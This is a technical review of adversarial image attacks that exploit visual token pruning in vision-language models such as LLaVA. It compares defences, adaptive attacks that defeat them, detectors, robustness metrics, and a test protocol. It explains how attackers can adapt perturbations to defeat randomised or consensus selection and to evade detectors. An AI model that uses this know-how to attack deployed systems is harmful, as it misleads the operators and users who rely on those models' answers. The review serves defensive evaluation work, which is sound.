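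Under CIRA, only 0.3% to 12.3% of the tokens that ranked high enough to be kept on the clean image still ranked that high, depending on the budget. Li and colleagues then ran a close equivalent of the clean-ranking experiment, testing a defence that changes which tokens VisionZip selects but leaves the attacked content as it is. Averaged over four budgets, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 79.0% on POPE and from 36.3% to 49.5% on TextVQA, within about a point of the undefended model's accuracy on clean images. Selection therefore accounts for nearly all of CIRA's damage to the compressed model. The corrected selection both restores the displaced evidence and removes the distorted replacements, so these results don't show which of the two changes matters more.

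## Whether protection survives an attacker who knows the pruning rule

CAGE and CAA, like the defence that restored accuracy under CIRA, tried to protect pruned models by changing what the compressor can select. Gu and colleagues claim that pruning itself protects the model, and that claim needs testing against an attacker who knows the selection rule. Of the three teams, only Li and colleagues ran such a test. The others tested their defences against attacks designed without knowledge of those defences.

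### Penalising unstable scores and choosing at random

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two defences against CAGE, using LLaVA with VisionZip. The first favours tokens whose attention scores stay steady when the image changes slightly. It adds faint random noise to the image four times, records the CLS attention aᵢ that each token receives, and ranks the tokens by

sᵢ = mean(aᵢ) − 2 · std(aᵢ),

where std is the standard deviation over the four noisy copies. Suppose one token's attention averages 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.008, and another's averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Their scores are 0.004 and 0.006, so the second token ranks higher although it receives half as much attention.

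The second defence makes the selection harder to predict by randomly keeping K of the 2K highest-ranked tokens, where K is the token budget. The table gives accuracy on VQA-v2 in per cent, first on clean images and then under CAGE.

| Tokens kept | No defence | Penalty for unstable scores | Random choice from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (full model) | 74.5 / 49.4 | 74.1 / 48.2 | 74.3 / 50.7 |
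| 192 | 73.4 / 46.5 | 72.7 / 49.9 | 72.8 / 48.6 |
| 128 | 72.1 / 45.1 | 70.9 / 50.0 | 72.1 / 47.6 |
| 64 | 69.3 / 43.0 | 68.3 / 48.4 | 69.1 / 46.6 |
| 32 | 68.4 / 43.1 | 66.9 / 45.3 | 68.0 / 46.1 |
| 16 | 63.2 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 45.5 | 63.5 / 42.8 |

At 128 tokens, the penalty raises robust accuracy from 45.1% to 50.0% and lowers clean accuracy from 72.1% to 70.9%. The random choice raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that favouring stable or random tokens substantially degrades clean performance, but the loss in their results is at most 1.5 points. The bigger weakness is that, even with the penalty, CAGE at 128 tokens still removes almost four-fifths of the accuracy that the image adds to LLaVA's no-image score of 44.3%.

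The top row roughly shows the noise in these results. A model that keeps all 576 tokens does no selection, so neither defence should affect it, yet robust accuracy changed by 1.2 points with one and 1.3 with the other. The penalty's gains of 3.4 to 5.4 points at 64 to 192 tokens are large enough to be convincing, but the random choice's gains of 2.1 to 3.6 points at the same budgets are less convincing.

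Those smaller gains may not come from unpredictability. CAGE mostly corrupts the content of highly ranked tokens. A new selection can't repair those tokens, but it can include cleaner ones. At a budget of 64, about half of the randomly chosen tokens come from ranks 65 to 128, which CAGE weights less. A control that always kept every second token in the pool would show whether the randomness itself helps.

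Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not redesign CAGE for either defence. Adapting it to the penalty looks easy because the mean and standard deviation are smooth functions of the attention scores. The attacker could compute sᵢ over several noisy copies and use it in place of plain attention throughout CAGE.

### Why random selection calls for an averaged attack

A gradient computed from one run of a randomised model describes only that run's selection. If the model keeps 64 tokens from a pool of 128, two runs have on average only 32 tokens in common. A perturbation fitted to one selection therefore targets many tokens that will be missing when the model actually answers. The attacker should instead maximise the average loss over the random draws r:

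maximise E[ L(x + δ, r) ], with gradient ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(x + δ, rⱼ).

The attacker averages the gradients from n fresh selections at each PGD step, as in the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning. This method, usually called expectation over transformation, takes about n times as much computation. But it doesn't require the attacker to try every possible selection, of which this example has more than 10³⁷.

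Averaging deals only with the randomness. The pool is itself a top-k selection, so to change which tokens enter it, an attacker still needs a loss on the scores or a smooth substitute for the top-k step.

For CAGE's distortion loss, the attacker doesn't even need to sample. Every token in the pool C has the same chance of being in the kept set S, so the expected distortion of the kept tokens is

E[ (1/K) Σ_{i∈S} dᵢ ] = (1/2K) Σ_{i∈C} dᵢ.

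The right-hand side is the average distortion over the whole pool. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore spread the attack evenly over 2K tokens instead of concentrating it on K. This may weaken the attack only slightly. In the earlier experiment on matching token budgets, an attack on 192 tokens was almost exactly as strong against a 64-token model as an attack on 64 tokens.

Random selection also gives the attacker repeated chances. If an attacked image fails on 20% of draws, submitting it five times gives a 67% chance of at least one failure.

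### Masking suspect regions

CAA promotes unimportant patches, so a defender who knows this can try to find and remove those patches before the model answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing what to mask, with LLaVA as the target. The table gives the pruned model's accuracy in per cent.

| Regions masked | Clean images | Images attacked with CAA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 33.7 |
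| Those LLaVA ranks highest | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Those LLaVA ranks lowest | 83.6 | 34.2 |
| Those Qwen2.5-VL ranks lowest | 80.6 | 39.8 |
| Random | 81.9 | 40.4 |

Masking the regions that LLaVA ranks highest stops the attack, since accuracy is then about the same with and without the attack. But masking also lowers accuracy on clean images by 18.5 points, because those regions usually contain the evidence. The full model's accuracy with the same mask fits this explanation. It is 93.5% on attacked images, where the mask removes promoted background patches, but only 85.0% on clean ones. Masking every image would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 36% of the images were attacked.

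The other masks preserve clean accuracy better but mostly miss the attack. LLaVA's choice of unimportant regions is unreliable because CAA has already manipulated its ranking. Qwen2.5-VL often disagrees with LLaVA about which regions are unimportant, and the mask based on Qwen2.5-VL's ranking did no better than a random one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call these defences adaptive, meaning that the defender knows the attack. They did not test an attacker who knows about the mask. Such an attacker might leave the important patches at the top of the ranking and move the perturbed ones to just below them. The mask would then remove the important patches, and the compressor would choose the perturbed ones from the rest.

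### Consensus over four shifted views

Li and colleagues designed Translation-Consensus Selection to counter CIRA. It keeps tokens that rank highly in several slightly shifted copies of the image:

1. Make four views: the original image, one shifted by 7 pixels horizontally, one shifted by 7 pixels vertically, and one shifted both ways. Reflected pixels fill the gaps at the edges.
2. Run the vision encoder on all four and collect the tokens' attention scores.
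3. Shift the three displaced grids of scores back into line with the original. Seven pixels is half a patch, so this step interpolates between neighbouring patches.
4. Convert each token's rank r in each view to 1 − (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of tokens, and average the four values.
5. Keep the K tokens with the highest averages, taking their content from the unshifted image.

Using ranks instead of raw scores prevents a single very high score from dominating the average. A token that ranks first in one view but 400th in the other three averages 0.48, well below the 0.83 of a token that ranks 100th in all four.

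This works against CIRA because most of the tokens it promotes rank highly only in the original view. Depending on the budget, 64% to 88% of them reach the top K in just one of the four views, and fewer than 2.5% do so in all four, compared with 20% to 44% of the tokens selected on clean images. This is probably because CIRA fits its pixel changes to one patch grid, and a half-patch shift mixes them differently.

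The defence has little effect on ordinary performance. Averaged over four budgets, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on POPE and 0.3 on TextVQA, and rose by about 0.4 on MME. The encoder processes four images instead of one, but the language model does no extra computation.

Against standard CIRA, the defence cut compression-specific failures from 18.22% to 3.39%, about the rate for CIRA without its selection loss. It helped less against CAGE, where failures fell from 5.72% to 3.86%.

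The four shifts are fixed and public, so an attacker can optimise over all of them without any random sampling. Li and colleagues built this adaptive version of CIRA by averaging its losses over the four views v:

L_adapt = (1/4) Σᵥ [ L_select⁽ᵛ⁾ + 0.8 · L_preserve⁽ᵛ⁾ ].

Here L_select is CIRA's selection loss and L_preserve is its content-preservation loss. The same perturbation has to work in all four views, and the bound and number of steps are unchanged. The table shows the percentage of compression-specific failures, averaged over POPE, TextVQA and MME.

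| Tokens kept | CIRA, no defence | CIRA, consensus | Adaptive CIRA, no defence | Adaptive CIRA, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| 32 | 26.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 22.0 |
| Average | 18.22 | 3.39 | 17.04 | 12.70 |

The adaptive attack brings the failure rate back to 12.70%, about three-quarters of what it achieves with no defence. The protection disappears at 192 tokens, but at 64 and 32 tokens the defence still prevents about 8 percentage points of failures. Consensus selection kept 63% to 71% of the tokens it would choose on the clean image under standard CIRA, but only 7% to 35% under the adaptive attack.

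An attacker who plans for the defence loses little if the defence is absent. Adaptive CIRA then causes nearly as many compression-specific failures as the standard version, and the full model's failure rate rises only from 6.9% to 7.3%.

A fair estimate of the remaining benefit compares failure rates under whichever of the two attacks is stronger in each case. The rate is 18.22% without the defence and 12.70% with it, or about 30% fewer failures. On TextVQA, the lowest average accuracy under either attack is 36.3% without the defence and 42.8% with it. The defended model's accuracy on clean images is 49.8%.

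A better attack could reduce this benefit further. Adaptive CIRA disrupts the ranking in each view separately instead of targeting the average rank that decides the selection. Li and colleagues also gave it no extra steps for the harder task. K-winners-take-all held up until attackers found a better gradient, which is a reason to treat 12.70% as a minimum. The tests also cover only VisionZip on LLaVA.

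Some protection therefore survives an attacker who knows the pruning rule, as it also did in Gu and colleagues' adaptive test of OOD-VTP. But consensus selection only makes pruning less harmful. Each remaining compression-specific failure is an image on which the full model still answers correctly, so the result doesn't support the claim that pruning makes a model more robust than keeping every token.

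### Detecting attacked images

A detector tries to flag attacked images without changing the token selection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built one that uses attention. With a threshold tuned on the same kind of attack it was tested on, it was 94% accurate and wrongly flagged 3% of clean images. With a threshold tuned on VEAttack instead, it wrongly flagged 8.3%. At that rate, if one image in a hundred were attacked, about nine out of ten alarms would be false.

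CAA is harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared each image with rotated, compressed and blurred copies of itself and found that clean and attacked images changed by similar amounts. A detector based on shifts in the model's predictions did no better than chance.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on FATA and other attacks, with each detector set to flag 5% of unattacked images. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each detector caught.

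| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATA | 2.4 | 13.4 | 49.7 |
| CAA | 2.7 | 46.8 | 53.3 |
| CAGE | 14.7 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| FATA without content preservation | 6.4 | 27.8 | 80.1 |

Feature Squeezing checks whether the model's answers change when the image is slightly transformed. It flagged FATA and CAA images less often than clean ones, probably because it ran on the full model, whose answers these attacks largely preserve. This version also scored the model's answers against the correct answers, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. Mahalanobis-Max measures how far an image's encoder features lie from those of clean images, so FATA's content-preservation loss helps the attack avoid detection.

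Yan and colleagues designed a detector, ML-ATD, that follows the features through the encoder, projector and language model and measures how far they move in the direction typical of attacked images. The researchers estimated that direction from the version of FATA without content preservation, which helps explain why ML-ATD catches that version most often. It still misses half of the FATA images.

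FATA achieves these low detection rates even though its loss has no term for evading the detectors. An attacker who knew about the attention-based detector could penalise changes in the share of attention on the top four tokens, since that share has a usable gradient. Yan and colleagues did not test an attack optimised to avoid detection, and neither did the CAGE and CAA papers.

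## How to measure the robustness of a compressed model

Feature Squeezing missed the FATA attack because it checked the full model's answers, which FATA barely changes. A robustness test that runs only the full model has the same weakness. Yan and colleagues found that FATA lowered LLaVA's average accuracy by 3.5 points when the model used all 576 tokens. On the same images, accuracy fell by 9.3 points at 64 tokens and 15.6 points at 16, compared with clean images with the same number of tokens.

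A good score with one compressor doesn't guarantee a good score with another. On TextVQA, the full model answered 86.6% of questions correctly under FATA. At 64 tokens, accuracy on those attacked images was 74.6% with VisPruner but 38.2% with PruMerge. Their clean accuracies were similar, at 82.6% for VisPruner and about 78% for PruMerge.

Testing a compressed model takes the least compute when it reuses images from an earlier attack on the full model. But robustness depends on the worst perturbation within the bound, and each reused image contains only one of the allowed perturbations, so accuracy on these images can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it. Reused images also miss many failures that only pruning causes. For example, VEAttack's images revealed far fewer of these failures than CIRA's.

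### The paired measures on 100 inputs

Researchers have proposed several measures that compare the full and pruned models on the same attacked images. Let C be accuracy on clean images and R accuracy on attacked ones, with the subscript f for the full model and p for the pruned one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who designed CAA, use the compression sensitivity gap:

CSG = R_f / C_f − R_p / C_p.

Yan and colleagues report full-token retention, SR = R_f / C_f, together with a conditional blinding rate, CBR. Li and colleagues use the compression-specific failure rate, CSFR. The last two require the results for each input:

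CBR = |F| / |T| and CSFR = |F| / |S|.

S is the set of inputs that both the full model and the pruned model answer correctly before the attack. T is the subset of S that the full model still answers correctly under attack, and F is the subset of T that the pruned model gets wrong under attack.

The table shows an invented set of 100 inputs.

| Clean image: full / pruned | Attacked image: full / pruned | Inputs |
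|---|---|---|
| right / right | right / right | 56 |
| right / right | right / wrong | 16 |
| right / right | wrong / wrong | 8 |
| right / wrong | right / wrong | 8 |
| right / wrong | wrong / wrong | 2 |
| wrong / wrong | wrong / wrong | 10 |

The full model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% under attack, and the pruned model's from 80% to 56%. The measures are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
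|---|---|---|
| Compression sensitivity gap | 80/90 − 56/80 | 18.9% |
| Full-token retention | 80/90 | 88.9% |
| Conditional blinding rate | 16/72 | 22.2% |
| Compression-specific failure rate | 16/80 | 20.0% |

The gap depends only on the four accuracies, so it can't show which inputs failed. Suppose another attack leaves both models correct on 48 of the 80 eligible inputs, breaks only the pruned model on 24 and breaks only the full model on 8. If nothing else changes, the four accuracies, the gap and the retention all stay the same, but the blinding rate rises to 33.3% and the compression-specific failure rate to 30%.

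A pruned model with a small gap can still be unsafe. The ordinary gradient attack by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues produces a gap of only −0.02 for LLaVA on POPE with FastV, because both versions of the model failed almost completely. The paired measures can't replace the pruned model's own robust accuracy, which is 56% in the invented example.

The blinding rate and the compression-specific failure rate can also rank attacks differently, because the blinding rate excludes inputs on which the attack breaks the full model and the failure rate keeps them in the denominator. Multiplying the blinding rate by the share of inputs that the full model still answers correctly under attack gives an approximate compression-specific failure rate. The table shows this estimate for the results of Yan and colleagues.

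| Attack | Blinding rate | Full model still right | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 43.1% | 35.5% | 15% |
| FATA without content preservation | 32.9% | 64.4% | 21% |
| FATA | 22.1% | 94.7% | 21% |
| CAA | 15.7% | 91.2% | 14% |

CAGE has almost twice FATA's blinding rate but a lower failure rate. The conversion is approximate because the share in the middle column covers every input the full model answered correctly before the attack, including some the pruned model got wrong.

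### Three results for the same attack

Published results for CAA vary widely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported an average gap of 47.61% at a perturbation bound of 32/255. Yan and colleagues measured a blinding rate of 15.7% at 2/255, and Li and colleagues found a compression-specific failure rate of 3.24% on LLaVA at 4/255.

The choice of measure explains little of the difference between the highest and lowest figures. On POPE, in the original tests with FastV, LLaVA answered correctly on 92.0% of CAA's images without pruning and 36.3% with it. The full model was therefore right and the pruned one wrong on at least 55.6% of the inputs. At most 13.8% of all inputs were ineligible because one version had failed on the clean image, so at least 41.8% of all inputs were compression-specific failures, or at least 48% of the eligible ones. Li and colleagues measured 2.90% on POPE with the same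 compressor and a similar number of tokens.

The lower bound probably accounts for much of that drop. CAA changes only the patches behind low-ranked tokens, so it may need large changes to move those tokens up the ranking. But a small bound doesn't prevent such failures in general. CIRA's average failure rate on POPE with VisionZip stayed between 14.9% and 20.8% when Li and colleagues varied the bound from 2/255 to 8/255 and the number of steps from 50 to 150.

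Results also depend on the model. At the same bound of 4/255, CAA's average failure rate on Qwen3-VL with TextVQA ranged from 31% to 42% across compressors. But pruning alone had lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 52.6% or less, so many of the remaining correct answers were probably fragile. None of these budgets kept 80% of clean accuracy, the minimum that Yan and colleagues set for LLaVA. The smallest budgets in their own tests on Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 also fell short, keeping only about 73%.

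The studies also choose their questions differently. The CAGE paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and the CIRA paper sample TextVQA questions at random, and they report clean accuracies for LLaVA of 57.5% and 60.3%. The CAA and FATA papers select questions that depend on the image, and they report 88.2% and 92.0%. Yan and colleagues show that this selection also affects accuracy under attack. With VisionZip at 64 tokens, LLaVA's accuracy under FATA was 87.6% on unfiltered TextVQA questions and 70.9% on the filtered set. At 16 tokens, the figures were 68.8% and 30.6%.

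The meaning of "64 tokens" varies. For LLaVA, Yan and colleagues select or merge the tokens into 64 representatives, then fill all 576 positions before the projector with copies of them. The language model still receives 576 vectors, so its computation doesn't shrink. An operator who prunes for speed would pass on only the 64, so these results may not apply to that system.

### How much failure random noise causes

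A pruned model may fail on an altered image even when the alteration wasn't designed to exploit pruning. The version of FATA designed only to preserve content had a blinding rate of 14.5%, close to CAA's 15.7%. Yan and colleagues used about 3,600 distinct questions that the full model had answered correctly, so the difference could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues tested CIRA without its selection loss, which gives a similar reference point. With VisionZip, this version's failure rate was 3.68%, higher than CAA's average of 2.79%. Their algorithm starts from the clean image, where no token has yet left the selection, so the remaining loss and its gradient are zero. In exact arithmetic, the image would never change. Rounding errors may have started the perturbation, since PGD takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is. Alternatively, the code may differ from the published algorithm.

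A better control would add random noise within the same bound and score the noisy images the same way as the attacked ones. It should also include the clean image, saved and reloaded exactly like the attacked images, to catch failures caused by file conversion.

Testers should give the noise control as many attempts per input as the attack. If a tester counts an input as broken when any of five attack runs succeeds, the tester should also try five noise samples on that input. Noise that breaks 5% of inputs in one attempt would break about 23% in five, if the attempts were independent.

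### Errors in the published gaps for CAA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested random noise, but their introduction describes the result misleadingly. It contrasts CAA's gap of 47.61% with a gap of 2.36% for "baseline attacks". The 2.36% is the average for random noise over 27 combinations of model, question set and compressor, and excludes their other baseline, the ordinary gradient attack.

In the January 2026 version of the paper, eight of the nine FastV gaps for that gradient attack also do not match the accuracies printed beside them. The table shows four of the largest errors.

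| Model and questions | Printed gap | Recalculated gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MME | −0.432 | −0.015 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, MME | −0.400 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | −0.338 | −0.105 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, POPE | −0.156 | 0.039 |

For LLaVA on MME, the accuracies give 0.4713/0.8714 − 0.4650/0.8360 = −0.015. The full and pruned models therefore kept almost the same share of their clean accuracy, although the printed value suggests that pruning greatly weakened the attack. For LLaVA-NeXT on POPE, the printed value even has the wrong sign.

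The other two compressors have few such errors. Across all 27 combinations, the recalculated gap for the gradient attack averages about −8%, so the attack usually harmed the full model slightly more than the pruned one.

The paper's main result for CAA holds up under the same check. One of its 27 gaps is wrong, because the paper prints 0.334 for Qwen2.5-VL on POPE with SparseVLM, but the accuracies give 0.463. Correcting this raises the average gap from 47.6% to 48.1%.

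### A test protocol

These problems suggest testing the system as the operator will run it, with the same compressor, pruning layer and image processing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested CAA on LLaVA with pruning at layer 2. CAA's gap was 0.70 when they aimed the attack at layer 2 but 0.41 when they aimed it at layer 8, so using only the attack built for the wrong layer would have made the model look safer than it was.

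The tester should run each input below through both the full model and the pruned one.

| Input | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Clean image | Identifies errors that pruning alone causes |
| No image | Identifies answers that don't depend on the image |
| Random noise within the bound | Measures failures that need no attacker |
| Old attack on the full model | Shows what a cheap replay test would find |
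| Attack on the token ranking | Looks for failures from a changed selection |
| Attack on the pruned model's answer | Looks for any failure, whatever its cause |
| Gradient-free attack | Checks whether missing gradients hide failures |

The tester can use the no-image run either to filter the questions or to subtract the no-image accuracy, as in the corrected ratios for VEAttack. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported results with and without the filter.

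An operator who changes the token budget with demand needs to test every budget in use, not only the smallest, because failures don't always increase as the budget shrinks. Yan and colleagues show an image attacked with FATA for which Qwen3.5 with VisionZip gave the wrong answer at two larger budgets but the correct one when it kept a ninth of its tokens.

The attack on the pruned model's answer should include the compressor in its optimisation. Yan and colleagues did this in their version of FATA for Qwen3.5, which has access to the correct answers and the language model's gradients. In simplified form, it maximises

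1.5·L_pruned + 0.25·D_rank + 0.05·D_comp − L_full − L_distill.

L_pruned is the loss on the correct answer when the model prunes its tokens. The attack switches between four compressors from step to step. The two D terms use approximate scores for the compressors to push tokens just above the cutoff down and tokens just below it up. L_full is the full model's loss on the correct answer, and L_distill measures how far the full model's predictions have moved from those on the clean image. Subtracting L_full and L_distill preserves the full model's behaviour.

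Those last two terms help find failures that a test of the full model would miss. They also restrict the attack, and an attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to keep the full model's answer correct. A tester measuring the pruned model's robust accuracy should therefore run the attack again without those terms.

Testing with a single gradient is not enough, as the defences that failed between 2018 and 2020 showed. The tester should try the ordinary gradient, the full model's gradient and the gradient of a smooth substitute for top-k selection. If the compressor chooses tokens at random, each gradient should be averaged over many draws. If the system includes a defence, the attack must target the defence too.

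Gradient-free attacks need a higher query limit than the 600 in the CAA study and a control run on the full model. If a gradient-free attack finds many failures that the gradient attacks miss at the same bound, the gradients are probably misleading.

To combine the results, the tester should count an input as robust only if the pruned model answers it correctly under every attack and at every budget:

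R_worst = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ min_K c(i, a, K).

Here n is the number of inputs, and c(i, a, K) is 1 if the model answers input i correctly under attack a with budget K, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pruned model has 56% accuracy under one attack and 60% under another. If it answers only 40% of the inputs correctly under both attacks, its robust accuracy is at most 40%, but reporting only the stronger attack would give 56%.

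The tester should report the compression-specific failure rate alongside this figure, to show how much of the problem a test of the full model would miss. The tester should calculate this rate separately for each attack and budget, and show the rate for random noise next to it.

### Models and tasks without test results

The evidence comes mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the same type of card. Larger models may recover better from missing evidence, or they may depend on details that pruning removes, but these studies don't test either possibility.

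Nearly all the tasks are questions about a single image, with short answers that a program can score. The CAA, CAGE, FATA and CIRA studies don't test video, although pruning saves the most computation there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that the LongVA model turns a 128-frame video into more than 18,000 visual tokens, about 31 times as many as LLaVA uses for one image. They also give autonomous driving as a setting where a pruning failure could cause an accident, but their experiments use only standard question sets.

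The compressors all come from published research, and the researchers ran them on open models. A commercial service may combine pruning with image resizing, quantisation or a budget that changes with demand. An outside tester can measure the service's accuracy on attacked images but can't rerun them without pruning to find out whether pruning caused the errors.
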